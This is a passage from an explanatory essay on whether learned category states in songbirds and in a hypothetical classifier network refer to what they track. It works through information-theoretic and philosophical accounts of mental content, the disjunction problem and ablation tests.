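# Does a learned category refer to what it tracks? Testing for reference without an interpreter

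## A song-matching bird and the question of reference

A male song sparrow hears a neighbour sing and answers with the same song from his own repertoire. Biologists call this song-type matching. To do it, he has to sort what he hears into one of several categories he has learned, and some state of his brain must differ depending on the result. We can call this his *category state*. An artificial network that sorts recordings of birdsong also has category states, which are patterns of activation that go with particular classes of recording.

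Reference is the relation by which a state is about a thing or a kind of thing, so that it can apply to it rightly or wrongly. The word "sparrow" refers to sparrows, so someone who points at a finch and calls it a sparrow has made a mistake. It is less clear whether a category state inside a bird or a network refers to anything. The state may only correlate with certain sounds and influence behaviour, while the idea that it is "about" a song comes entirely from the people watching. Philosophers of mind treat this as a question about mental content, and neuroscientists and engineers face it whenever they call a pattern of activity a "representation" of something.

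### Song types, repertoires and notes

A male song sparrow has a *repertoire* of about nine songs, give or take two, called *song types* (Beecher, 2021, *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*). Each lasts two or three seconds and consists of five or six distinct elements whose order matters. A bird's song types differ from one another as much as songs taken at random from nine different birds, and they share no feature that identifies the singer. In the western, resident populations that Beecher describes, a young male learns his songs from the birds in the area where he settles, so he shares some types with each neighbour, usually a different set with each.

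Beecher describes a typical dispute between two birds that share song types A, B and C. Bird 1's mate finds a good nest site just over the boundary, so Bird 1 goes there and sings B. Bird 2, some way off and out of sight, can sing B′, his own version of B, which is a type match and a low-level threat. He can also sing A′ or C′, which acknowledges Bird 1 without escalating, or back down by singing a song they don't share. If Bird 2 does match, Bird 1 can stay on B, which signals that he is ready to escalate, or switch to another song.

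Beecher concludes from exchanges like this that no song in the repertoire has a particular meaning. The songs carry about three messages, which he glosses as "back off", "I hear you and know who you are" and "I'm busy now", and which message a song carries depends on who is listening. This finding is about songs as signals between birds, whereas the category state is inside the listener. That state could refer to type B even if B, sung across a boundary, refers to nothing. Similarly, a person's recognition of a wordless tune is about the tune even though the tune isn't about anything.

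Among songbirds of this kind, researchers know most about the notes of the swamp sparrow, a close relative. Williams and Lachlan (2022), in *Evidence for cumulative cultural evolution in bird song*, describe nearly all of its notes as simple sweeps in frequency. Plotted by duration and change in frequency, the notes of one population form a few clusters, called *note categories* (six, seven or eight in New York, depending on the method). The bird strings two to five notes into a syllable and repeats the syllable ten to fifteen times to make a song. New York birds also hear the categories. In field playbacks, they treated short and long notes as two types, even though the experimenters varied the duration continuously.

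The clusters differ in number and position between populations, and Williams and Lachlan take this as a sign that the categories are learned and culturally transmitted, not innate. Inborn bias still limits which syllables the birds learn. Young swamp sparrows that hear syllables from their own species and another learn only those of their own.

Great tits sing one to six song types, and according to *Cultural Transmission, Evolution, and Revolution in Vocal Displays* they perceive the types in much the same way as researchers who sort the spectrograms by eye. So the birds do sort songs, and for this species, at least, "song type" seems to be more than a biologist's way of filing spectrograms. It is a further question whether the state that accompanies the sorting is about the songs.

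### Three claims about the category state

The weakest claim is *covariation*, which means that the bird's B-state occurs more often when a B song is sounding than when it is not. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, treats this as the most permissive sense of "representation". Any internal state qualifies if it depends statistically on some feature of the world and the dependence is not spurious. In that sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Engineers look for covariation in a network by training a separate model, called a probe, to predict some property from the network's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which reviews such methods, a successful probe shows that the information is present. It doesn't show whether the network depends on that information,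 which may be left over from earlier processing.

*Control of behaviour* is the stronger claim that the category state causally affects what the bird sings next. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference between carrying information and controlling behaviour with a task in which a subject watches a field of moving dots and judges which way the field drifts overall. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the direction of some dot or cluster, but perhaps only a few contribute to the judgement. The well-known evidence that one brain area, MT, contributes is that interfering with it changes monkeys' decisions on such tasks.

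The third claim, that the state *refers* to the song, does not follow from control. An experiment on language models illustrates this. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that injecting activation states from one model into another measurably affected what the second model did, but the text it then generated diverged in content from the source. The paper claims a causal effect and expressly disclaims any shared reference between the two models.

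The third claim adds the possibility of being wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske made this point with the notion of indicating, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out. A state can indicate that there is a fire only if there is a fire, so indication cannot be false, whereas a belief or any other state with *content* can be. Content is the condition that has to hold for the state to be correct. When Joan sees a small fox in poor light and takes it for a cat, her state has its usual content, but the animal is not a cat. This is *misrepresentation*, and many philosophers regard the capacity for it as essential to representing anything at all.

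Baker and colleagues describe a case in which covariation does not reveal an error. Two people look at the same scene, one of them through prism glasses that flip the image. The person wearing the glasses reaches left for an object on the right. A natural explanation is that this person's visual system has the location wrong. But both people's visual states depend on the scene to the same degree, so a measure of statistical dependence is the same for both.

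Researchers disagree about whether a test for representation in networks must require the possibility of error. The philosopher Harding proposed three criteria, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises: a pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the pattern must be capable, in principle, of misrepresenting the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a list meant for diagnosing representations can do without it. That may be right for a diagnostic list, but a test for reference still needs the criterion, because if a state could never apply wrongly, there would be no reason to say more than that it covaries with the song and controls the reply.

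Each of the three claims also needs its own evidence, because a later one can be true when an earlier one is false. Random firing in a bird's brain could control its reply without tracking anything outside the bird, and a person can think about a unicorn even though nothing covaries with unicorns.

### That song, or a song of type B

"Refers to the song" could mean either that the state picks out the individual song now sounding or that it classes something as a song of type B. Quilty-Dunn and Green, in *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, introduce the difference with a chameleon that turns from bright chartreuse to dull green as someone watches. The viewer sees the colour change and also sees that the same animal had both colours. Perception therefore both picks out an individual and attributes properties to it. The philosopher Tyler Burge compares the result to a phrase of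 the form "that F", in which "that" picks out the individual and "F" attributes a property to it.

Psychologists can test for the first job separately. In a multiple-object tracking experiment, a participant sees, say, eight items on a screen, four of which flash to mark them as targets. All the items then move around, and people can typically keep track of about four. Other experiments show that people can keep tracking an object when its features change, and even when they lose information about those features. In the laboratory, reference to a particular takes the form of tracking one individual while its properties change.

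A plain classifier takes in a recording and puts it in a class. If it receives the same recording twice, it enters the same state twice, and it carries nothing over to mark the second playing as a new event or as the same one again. So its category state can at most attribute a kind. The set-up supplies the particular, since there is only ever one recording at the input. Similarly, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that ordinary probes recover a concept such as *cat* and not a proposition such as *the cat sat on the mat*. An error requires both a kind and something to which the system misapplies it, and in a classifier that something is whatever recording it has just received.

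The sparrow, by contrast, answers one neighbour among several, and a dispute can run through a whole series of songs, so some state in him probably tracks an individual. That state need not be the one that sorts the song into a category. For the category state, the open question in both systems is whether it refers to a kind, and if so, which kind.

### Six candidates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of whether a state has any content from the question of which content it has. The second question is hard because several things are usually present whenever the state occurs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog. The state covaries with the dog, but also with the pattern of reflected light and the image on the retina. Philosophers call the stimulation at the sense organ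 *proximal* and the thing in the world *distal*. Because the state is causally linked to the dog, the light and the retinal image, a causal link alone does not determine which of them it represents.

The sparrow's B-state has at least six candidate referents. To see how they differ, suppose an experimenter hides a loudspeaker at the boundary and plays a recording of Bird 2 singing his version of B while Bird 2 is far away.

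| Candidate | What the state would be about | Is the state correct when the loudspeaker plays? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern at the ear | The vibration that reaches the bird's eardrums | Yes |
| Note duration | A note of a certain length | Yes, if the recording preserves the length |
| Song type | A song of type B, whoever sings it | Yes, if a recording counts as a song |
| Particular rival | Bird 2 | No |
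| Own motor programme | The routine for singing the listener's own B | Yes, if that routine is the one now being readied |
| Instruction | Nothing it describes: "reply with B" | Neither true nor false |

The same event counts as right, wrong or neither depending on the candidate, so it matters which candidate is correct, and the candidates can be tested.

Each of these candidates is a serious one. The pattern at the ear is the simplest hypothesis, since every effect of the song on the bird passes through it. The swamp sparrow playbacks support note duration, but Williams and Lachlan report that Pennsylvania birds group a note of intermediate length with the short notes when it opens a syllable and with the long notes when it closes one. A state that followed duration alone could not do that. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages* notes that song sparrows match more or less often depending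 on who is singing, which makes the rival a candidate, and experiments on which song a bird chooses in reply can add to this evidence. The motor programme is a candidate because a match is by definition the listener's own version of the song, so the bird has to get from the sound to a routine of his own in any case.

The last candidate is that the B-state is an instruction to sing B. An instruction has content, but it is judged by whether the system carries it out, and the state of the world when it was issued does not make it false. If the B-state is only an instruction, it can misfire or go unheeded, but it cannot be false about the neighbour's song. There may also be no single best candidate. Neurobiologists have known for decades which part of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and triggers the strike at prey, but as Baker and colleagues point out, researchers still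 disagree about what the response represents.

### Two kinds of interpreter

To test any of these candidates, a researcher plays the songs, measures the states and records what they seem to be about. She is like a codebreaker working on a message whose meaning was there before she arrived, and she can get it wrong. Other interpreters create the meaning. A knot in a handkerchief is about buying bread only because its owner takes it that way. Someone whose reading makes a state mean what it does is a *constitutive interpreter*. Testing for reference "without an interpreter" rules out only constitutive interpreters, so researchers can still discover what a state is about.

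The constitutive interpreter is excluded because relying on her would make the explanation circular. Her reading of the bird's state is itself about something, so if it explains why the bird's state refers, we still have to explain why her reading does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the requirement in terms of "original" intentionality, meaning aboutness that a state does not borrow from another state that already has it. It is easy to violate this requirement by accident. Dretske's analysis of indication mentioned the receiver's background knowledge, and since knowledge is already about things, the analysis needed revision before it could ground a theory of content.

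Experimenters can introduce their own interpretation in the same way. Whether a rat's brain holds *useful* information about the texture of a maze wall depends on what we think the rat is doing. Texture doesn't matter for running the maze, but it may be vital for climbing out. Baker and colleagues observe that when researchers go by usefulness, nothing determines which description of the task is right. So if a researcher concludes that the sparrow's state refers to song types because the bird's task is to recognise them, that conclusion could rest on the researcher's own interpretation of the task.

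The circuits inside the bird that receive the category state are less of a problem. Landau and Keren write of downstream subsystems that "consume, interpret, and use" a representation, but the word "interpret" could mislead. A circuit that takes in the state and starts a reply is a *consumer* of the state, and it doesn't need to interpret what the state means.

### An invented network

A second system, simpler than a sparrow, is useful here because an experimenter can read and change its inner states. Suppose the builders of a network train it on correctly labeled recordings of two song types, A and B, until it labels most new recordings correctly. Between its input and output, the network has an internal state, R, that is either active or inactive for each recording. The builders then test the network on 200 recordings not used in training.

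| Test recordings | R active | R inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of type A | 90 | 10 |
| 100 of type B | 20 | 80 |

R is clearly related to type A, but nothing so far shows whether the later layers use R. Most of the six candidates carry over from the sparrow to the network with small changes. The pattern at the ear becomes the numbers at the input, the rival becomes the individual bird on the recording, and the sparrow's own motor programme becomes the output "A", since the network has no voice. The sparrow has no counterpart to the network's labels, which people wrote with song types in mind. It is not yet clear whether this makes those people constitutive interpreters or only part of the network's history.

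R activates for 20 of the B recordings. Calling these activations mistakes assumes that R means "type A", which is the question to be settled. R might instead refer to short opening notes, which most A songs have. If the 20 B recordings also open with a short note, R was right all 20 times. Or R might refer to whatever activates it, including A songs and certain B songs, in which case it can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The 20 activations are errors according to the builders' labels, but those labels don't establish what R refers to.

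## Measuring how well the state covaries with the song

Covariation is the easiest claim about a category state to test, because it requires only a record of which songs played and what the state did each time. A researcher can then calculate how closely the sparrow's B-state, or the network's R, covaries with each candidate referent. Several philosophers have defended careful versions of the view that the state refers to whichever candidate it covaries with most closely.

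### Counting the bits

The table of R's responses to 200 recordings is a *confusion table*. It has a row for each class of input and a column for each response, so it shows which classes the system mixes up. The simplest summary is accuracy. If we read "R active" as "A" and "R inactive" as "B", R gets 90 + 80 = 170 recordings right out of 200, or 85%. But accuracy depends on how common the classes are. On a test set with nine A recordings for every B, a state that was always active would score 90% without distinguishing A from B.

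*Mutual information* avoids this. It measures how much of our uncertainty about one thing goes away, on average, when we learn another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For a question with two possible answers, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the uncertainty (or *entropy*) is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Half the test recordings are of type A, so the uncertainty about song type is 1 bit before checking R. R is active for 110 recordings, of which 90 are A, so p is about 0.82 and the uncertainty drops to 0.68 bits. R is inactive for the other 90 recordings, of which 10 are A, and the uncertainty drops to 0.50 bits. The average uncertainty, weighted by how often R is active or inactive, is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.60 bits. R therefore carries 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 bits about song type, compared with 0 bits for a state that was always active.

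This number depends on the test set as well as the network. If A songs made up only a tenth of the recordings, and R still responded to 90% of A songs and 20% of B songs, R would carry about 0.14 bits about song type instead of 0.40, with no change inside the network. The number also doesn't show which song type R goes with. With the original test set, R carries 0.40 bits about whether a recording is of type A and the same amount about whether it is of type B, because every recording is one or the other. We have to look back at the table to see that R goes with A and not with B.

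R has only two settings, so a small table can show exactly how it covaries with song type. A brain area or network layer has hundreds of units or more, and most of their joint patterns will never occur twice, so a researcher can't tabulate them the same way. Instead she trains a probe, or *decoder*, on some of the recordings to guess the song type from the activity. She tests it on the rest, because a decoder with many adjustable parameters can memorise quirks of its training recordings. She then enters its guesses on the test recordings and the true song types in a confusion table. Apart from sampling error, the mutual information in that table is a lower bound on the information the activity carries about song type, because a decoder can lose information but can't add any.

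A very good decoder, on the other hand, could identify the song type from the vibrations of the eardrum, where nothing has sorted the songs yet. So a high score doesn't show that the animal or the network has a category state, only that its activity preserves the information needed to sort the songs. Evidence for a category state has to show a state that stays much the same within a class of songs and changes at the boundary between classes.

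### Where swamp sparrows divide short notes from long

*Neural Correlates of Categorical Perception in Learned Vocal Communication* (Prather, Nowicki and colleagues, 2009) provides the clearest evidence of this kind, using recordings from the brains of swamp sparrows. It builds on a field test that Nelson and Marler published twenty years earlier.

Nelson and Marler tested whether wild males in New York State hear the duration of a note as a continuous quantity or as short versus long. They replaced one note in a song with notes of similar frequencies but different durations, which increased in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. They played one version to a male on his territory repeatedly until he mostly stopped reacting, then switched to a version with a longer or shorter note. A male that hears a new song should become aggressive again, so renewed aggression shows that he noticed the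 change. The birds reacted strongly when the two durations lay on either side of about 13 milliseconds, but little or not at all to steps of the same relative size that stayed on one side. This is *categorical perception*, in which an animal perceives a continuously varying signal as discrete classes.

A bird that sorts sounds this way may still hear differences within a category. Sturdy, Bloomfield and colleagues (2007) report in *Auditory Category Perception as a Natural Cognitive Activity in Songbirds* that songbirds can tell members of the same category apart, though less easily than members of different categories, and that they apply the categories to examples they have not heard before.

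Prather and colleagues looked for neurons that behave the same way. They implanted small movable electrodes in adult males and recorded from HVC, a cluster of forebrain cells that songbirds use to learn, produce and perceive song. They grouped the cells by where each sends its output. One group sends it to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in song learning and perception. Of 29 cells in this group, from five birds, 24 responded to sound, and 23 of those typically responded to just one song type in the bird's repertoire, which is close to what "B-state" was supposed to name. The interneurons, which connect only to other cells inside HVC, responded to many or all of the songs.

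The experimenters then played each cell its own song type, replacing only one note throughout with a shorter or longer one, between 4 and 31 milliseconds. Of the 22 striatum-projecting cells tested, 19 responded strongly when the new note fell in the same category as the original, and weakly or not at all otherwise. Only 2 of 18 interneurons showed the same pattern. Longer notes can also differ in how fast they sweep and how wide a range of frequencies they cover, so Prather and colleagues synthesised notes that held one or the other of these constant, and the cells' responses still depended on duration.

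The result had one puzzling feature. The cells switched at about 21 milliseconds, give or take 4, and not at 13. Either the cells had nothing to do with what the birds heard, or these birds divided the notes in a different place from Nelson and Marler's. The birds came from northwestern Pennsylvania, some 540 kilometres from the New York population, and their songs contained a different spread of note durations. So Prather and colleagues repeated the field test in Pennsylvania, playing each male one of three changes:

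| Change in note duration | Boundary it crosses | Response of Pennsylvania males |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 ms | Neither | Little or none |
| 8 to 16 ms | New York birds' (13 ms) | Little or none |
| 16 to 32 ms | Pennsylvania neurons' (21 ms) | Strong |

Of the two changes, the Pennsylvania birds noticed only the one that New York birds had ignored. The neural responses had predicted this difference in perception before anyone measured it, which is much better evidence than a correlation found after the fact. For most of the birds, though, neural responses and behaviour are linked only at the level of the population. The neural recordings came from five captive birds and the behaviour from wild ones, and only one bird supplied both. Prather and colleagues plausibly take the difference between populations as a sign that birds learn the boundary, but they didn't raise birds on different songs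 to check.

The recordings are less decisive evidence for choosing among the six candidates. Each cell responds to one song type, which fits a state about the song type, but the recordings also fit a state about note duration. The state could also be about the bird's own motor programme, because in the five cells that the experimenters also recorded while he sang, the activity when he sang his song corresponded precisely to the activity when he heard it.

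### A category boundary that moves with expectation

Prather's birds heard each altered song without any hint of what was coming. The preprint *Context-dependent sensory modulation underlies Bayesian vocal sequence perception* (Sainburg, McPherson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that gave starlings such hints. The experimenters used a neural network to synthesise nine series of syllables, each changing smoothly from one natural syllable to another in 128 steps. Twenty starlings learned to peck left for one half of a series and right for the other. The experimenters then played a cue syllable first, which made one side 75% or 87.5% probable. Over 4.8 million trials, the point at which the birds switched from left to right moved in the direction of the cue. It moved further when the cue was more reliable and when the bird was less sure about the syllable.

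This is roughly what a bird should do if it combines the evidence correctly. Suppose a syllable is three times as likely to come from the right-hand category as from the left, judging by sound alone, but the cue makes left seven times as likely as right. The combined odds are 7 to 3 in favour of left, so the bird should peck left. If the syllable came from the right-hand category, the experimenters score that peck as an error, although nothing in the bird has gone wrong. The birds weren't perfectly Bayesian, however, because the cue raised the overall rate of pecks to one side as well as moving the boundary.

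Sainburg and colleagues also recorded from auditory regions of the forebrain in ten birds. If neurons there combined sound with expectation, their responses to different syllables in the expected category should have become more alike. Instead, they became slightly less alike, as if expectation had sharpened hearing for the sounds likely to come next. *How perceptions are influenced by expectations*, a Mapping Ignorance article on the version that *Nature Neuroscience* published in 2025, likewise reports that the sensory regions stay unbiased and that the bias enters later, in regions for decisions and movement. At least in the preprint, the recordings did not come from motor regions, so the claim about where the bias enters is an inference.

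"The category state" may therefore refer to more than one state, since a sensory state and a decision state can respond differently to the same sound. The study also shows how a measurement in bits can mislead. If the two categories are equally common, the stronger cue alone carries about 0.46 bits about which category comes next. A state in the bird that only registered the cue would therefore carry more information about the target syllable, before it had even sounded, than R does about song type.

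### Reference as the best statistical match

Covariation is still a plausible basis for reference. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* calls concepts of physical correlation the most popular approach to explaining how a physical system could represent anything. The approach is attractive because a correlation holds whether or not anyone notices it. R would correlate with A songs just as closely if its builders had never looked, so the correlation doesn't depend on a constitutive interpreter.

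Fred Dretske gave the idea its classic form in 1981. As Artiga and Sebastián state his definition in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a state R carries the information that S is the case if, given certain background conditions, P(S | R) = 1, while P(S) is less than 1 on the background conditions alone. In other words, R makes S certain when the background conditions alone don't.

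Applied to the network, the definition gives a severe result. P(type A | R active) is 90/110, or 0.82, so R does not carry the information that a recording is of type A. By this standard the 0.40 bits count for nothing. Artiga and Sebastián point out that hardly any two natural states are tied together so tightly. And like indication, a guarantee of this kind could never be false. (Dretske saw this and tried to confine the guarantee to a learning period.)

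Later theories drop the requirement of certainty and compare candidates instead. The philosopher Chris Eliasmith holds that a neural state represents whichever causally related thing has the highest statistical dependence with it. The causal requirement would exclude the starling's cue-follower, since the target syllable does not help cause it. *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (Usher, 2001) proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as specified by mutual information. *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass, 2020) uses information theory to develop another causal theory that addresses the same problem of error.

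Usher's version is precise enough to try on the network. He doesn't use the average over the whole table, which gave 0.40 bits, but compares single entries. Artiga and Sebastián reduce his proposal to a pair of conditions, which we can call the *forward* and the *backward* condition:

- Forward: P(R | S) is higher for the thing S that R represents than for any other thing.
- Backward: P(S | R) is higher for R than for any other state of the system.

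When song types A and B are the only candidates, R passes both tests for type A. It is active for 90% of A recordings and 20% of B recordings, and a recording is more likely to be A when R is active (82%) than when it is inactive (11%). So R refers to type A, and it misrepresents the 20 B recordings that activate it. The tests also give a sign to an average that had none.

The proposal also handles states that are mostly false alarms, which seem to refute statistical theories. A vulnerable animal raises so many false alarms that its "danger" state usually occurs when there is no danger. Likewise, in the network where only a tenth of the songs are A, B songs cause two thirds of R's activations. But the forward condition depends on how R responds to each type, not on how common the types are, and R is still more likely to respond to an A song (90%) than to a B song (20%). Usher (2004), in *Comment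 on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, uses this to argue that error is an ordinary product of categorising under noise and doesn't require a malfunction. The starling that sensibly pecks the wrong side seems to support him.

Usher offers another argument from experiments in which monkeys first learned to sort pictures into cats and dogs and then had to attend to a different property, which he describes as having long legs. By his account, some cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to cats at first and to long-legged animals later. Current statistics seem to give the better answer about what these cells referred to after the change, since it would be odd to insist that they still referred to cats because they used to respond to them. Neuroscientists also rely on current statistics when they label a cell with the stimulus that excites it most, and Artiga and Sebastián concede that these theories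 may capture that practice well.

### The disjunction problem in numbers

Usher's conditions gave the expected answer because the list of candidates was short. The table of responses doesn't limit the candidates to "type A" and "type B", so we can add the property of being *either a type A recording or one of the 20 B recordings that activate R*. This property is artificial, or what philosophers call gerrymandered, but it is still well defined, since every recording either has it or doesn't.

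Of the 200 recordings, 120 have the gerrymandered property, and 110 of those activate R. None of the 80 recordings without the property activates R. Before R's state is known, the uncertainty about whether a recording has the property is 0.97 bits. When R is active, no uncertainty remains, because every recording that activates R has the property. When R is inactive, 10 of 90 recordings have it, which leaves 0.50 bits. R is inactive for 45% of the recordings, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.23 bits. R therefore carries 0.74 bits about the gerrymandered property, compared with only 0.40 bits about type A.

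| Property of the recording | Recordings with it | Share that activate R | Information R carries about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 100 | 90% | 0.40 bits |
| Type A, or one of the 20 B recordings | 120 | 92% | 0.74 bits |
| One of the 20 B recordings | 20 | 100% | 0.09 bits |
| Activates R | 110 | 100% | 0.99 bits |

This calculation shows the disjunction problem, because the measure favours a property for which none of the 20 activations counts as a mistake. The last row is a more extreme case, because R carries the most information about the property of activating R, and no activation could ever count as a mistake about that property.

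The stricter and looser theories both fail here. Dretske's definition requires certainty. R makes it certain that a recording has the gerrymandered property "A or one of the 20", but not that it is A, so R carries the first piece of information and not the second. Usher's forward condition does even worse if any property may compete. The 20 B recordings activate R every time, while type A recordings activate it 90% of the time, so R would refer to the 20 recordings that its builders count as errors.

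The obvious remedy is to limit which kinds count as candidates. Usher writes of the kind that is most likely to be present "rather than any other kind known by the network". If the network knows only A and B, this excludes the gerrymandered property. But we then need to explain what it means for a network to know a kind, and the natural answer, that it has a state that refers to that kind, already relies on reference. The philosopher Robert Rupert instead limits the candidates to natural kinds. According to Artiga and Sebastián, he counts a kind as natural if it is useful in a successful science that isn't itself about mental content.

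Simplicity might also rule out the gerrymandered property. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) suggest treating hypotheses about meaning as models with adjustable parameters. A researcher could then compare them by the Akaike Information Criterion, which favors models that fit the data and penalizes them for each parameter. The gerrymandered property looks like overfitting, since someone picked its 20 B recordings after seeing which ones activated R. None of those 20 would appear among 200 fresh recordings, so the two hypotheses would make the same predictions and the simpler one would score better.

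This rules out a bare list of recordings, but not a simple rival property. Suppose a short note opens 95 of the A recordings, including all 90 that activate R, and only the 20 B recordings that activate R. R would then carry about 0.84 bits about whether a recording opens with a short note, more than twice what it carries about song type. This property is no more complicated than "type A", it would apply to new recordings, and biologists find it useful, so neither the appeal to natural kinds nor the penalty for complexity excludes it.

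### Further trouble for the best match

The short opening note is an example of a general bias towards the proximal. If song type affects R only through the sound, the data-processing inequality implies that R cannot carry more information about the type than about the sound. For example, a perfectly categorical swamp sparrow neuron might respond to every note below 21 milliseconds and to none above. If Prather's ten replacement durations were played equally often, its response would carry 0.97 bits about whether the note is short or long, and the same amount about the exact duration, because the duration determines the category. Even an ideal category detector therefore carries no more information about the category than about the physical quantity, and a noisier one would usually carry more about the quantity.

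Artiga and Sebastián argue this point using the region of the human brain that responds to faces. Activity there probably depends more closely on earlier activity in the visual system than on faces, so the theory implies that the region represents another part of the brain. Eliasmith tries to avoid this result by adding that a state can't represent anything linked to it by an internal computation. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this rule still allows the region to represent light or things outside the head that look like faces, and that it wrongly excludes states that are about the body or the brain.

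Artiga and Sebastián also object that a state may be wrong more often than the theory permits. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. Suppose a predator's state occurs for 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies. Usher's forward condition then fails for bees, because the rate for bees is no higher than the rate for droneflies. If the bees evolve to look less like droneflies, the rate for bees falls and droneflies meet the condition instead. Yet the predator's avoidance makes sense only if its state means something like "bee" or "dangerous". They add that droneflies may be more common than bees, and complain that one could change the content of the state by killing some bees. This complaint is weaker than the rest, because the forward condition does not depend on how common things are, and the example works because the response rates are equal or reversed.

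The backward condition has a different problem, which is that only the best predictor of a thing can represent it. In one of Prather's birds, four cells responded to the same song type, but under Usher's condition only the cell that best predicts the song could refer to it. One could count the four cells as a single state, but this is harder to apply to Artiga and Sebastián's example. A person can see and hear the same moving object, and the visual and auditory states both seem to represent its path, even if one predicts it slightly better.

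Finally, Artiga and Sebastián object that anything with causes carries information about them, so a theory that selects the best-matching referent still needs a way to determine which states refer in the first place. Isaac (2018), who defends an information-based theory of content, assumes that events have content in virtue of statistical correlations. Someone who doubts that a classifier's R refers to anything has no reason to grant this assumption.

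### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

The philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem without giving up the idea behind these theories. As Zalabardo explains Fodor's approach, a lawful relation singles out the property that a judgement expresses. Errors involve lawful relations too, so Fodor proposed to distinguish the relation that fixes the content from the ones that produce mistakes by looking at how they depend on one another.

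Someone who sees a cow on a dark night may think "horse". The cow causes this thought only because it looks like a horse and horses cause "horse" thoughts. Horses would still cause them if cows did not, as they would in a person whose eyesight was good enough to tell the two apart. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. A state refers to A, and not to "A or B", if B triggers the state only because A does, and A would still trigger it if B did not.

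For the network, the claim is that the 20 B recordings activate R only because A recordings do. The confusion table cannot test this because it records only how often R was active, not what would happen if either kind of recording stopped activating it. To find out, the builders could retrain one copy of the network until the 20 B recordings no longer activate R, then count how many A recordings still do. They could retrain another copy until A recordings no longer activate R, then count how many of the 20 B recordings still do.

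| | The 20 B recordings still activate R after the A link is cut | They no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| **A recordings still activate R after the B link is cut** | Two independent links, which favours "A or B" | B depends on A, which favours "A" |
| **They no longer do** | A depends on B, which favours "B" | Each depends on the other, so something they share may be the referent |

This experiment improves on comparing bits because it can count against the gerrymandered property even though that property covaries better with R. It is hard to run on a bird, but habituation may come closest. An experimenter could play A songs until the bird stops reacting, check whether the B songs he confuses with A have also lost their effect, and then repeat the test on a fresh bird, starting with those B songs. But habituation might only make the bird less interested in replying, without changing his category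 state.

Even in the network, the outcome could depend on how the builders cut the link. If they disconnected R from the units that detect short opening notes, R would probably stop responding to both the A recordings and the 20 B recordings. If they instead retrained the network on the A recordings one by one, the 20 B recordings could still activate R. Fodor's claim is about how the links depend on each other in the network as it is, but each retrained copy is a somewhat different network. To choose between the results, we would have to know which change disturbs the original network least, and there may be no neutral way to decide that.

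The proximal candidates are a problem here too. A songs activate R through the sounds they make, so if those sounds stopped activating R, A songs would stop activating it too. But if sparrows stopped singing type A and a loudspeaker produced the same sounds, R would still respond. The link from the song therefore depends on the link from the sound, but not the reverse, which makes the sound the referent. Fodor replied that no single pattern of stimulation is involved, because horses cause "horse" thoughts through an open-ended variety of sights and sounds, which may have nothing in common except that they come from horses. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a person, who can learn from hoofprints or a remark that a horse is nearby. It is much weaker for a network with one kind of input, and it fails if all the recordings that activate R share a short opening note.

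The objection most relevant to reference without an interpreter concerns what makes the dependence asymmetric. The natural explanation for the person on the dark road is that she applies "horse" to the cow because she means *horse* by it and mistakes the cow for one. That explanation already uses the meaning that the theory is supposed to explain. Fodor held that the dependence between the laws is enough, whatever explains it. But a ticket gate can show the same asymmetry. It opens for a good forgery only because it opens for real tickets, and better sensors would keep out the forgery while still letting real tickets through. Few people would conclude from this alone that the gate's open state refers to real tickets, and anyone who did would probably be thinking of what its designers built it to do.

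## Testing whether the system uses the information

Measures of covariation, and even Fodor's comparison of causal links, concern only what makes a category state occur, not what the state does afterwards. To find out whether a bird or a network uses the state, a researcher has to make an *intervention*, which means changing the state itself and seeing whether behaviour changes with it.

A system might not use information it carries for two reasons. The information may be in a form that the rest of the system can't act on. For example, the retina's output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but Baker and colleagues point out that the brain has to process it further before the object's identity becomes easy to extract. Or the information may be in a usable form but have no effect on anything. A probe can't detect this second case, because it reads the state directly,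 whether or not the rest of the system does.

### Removing a state from the network

Suppose the invented network labels a recording "A" whenever R is active and "B" whenever it is not. Its labels are then as accurate as R, at 85%. Suppose also that the builders find a second state, Q, and that a probe on Q correctly identifies the song type of 95% of new recordings. If the probe's mistakes fall equally on both types, Q carries about 0.71 bits about song type, compared with R's 0.40. Q, not R, would therefore refer to type A under Usher's backward condition.

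The builders then disable each state in turn, which engineers call *ablation*. They can hold the state at a fixed value. They can also shuffle it, so that the network processes each recording with the state's value from another recording, picked at random.

| Change to the network | A recordings labelled "A" | B recordings labelled "B" | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 85% |
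| Hold R inactive | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Shuffle R | about 55 of 100 | about 45 of 100 | about 50% |
| Remove Q | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 85% |

Without R, the network performs no better than chance, so it uses R. Removing Q does not lower its performance, although Q was the better predictor of song type.

The two ways of removing R give the same score, but the errors differ. Shuffling R makes the labels unrelated to the songs. Holding R inactive makes the network label everything "B", so it appears to improve on the B recordings, from 80 correct to 100. The builders therefore need to check which answers changed as well as how many.

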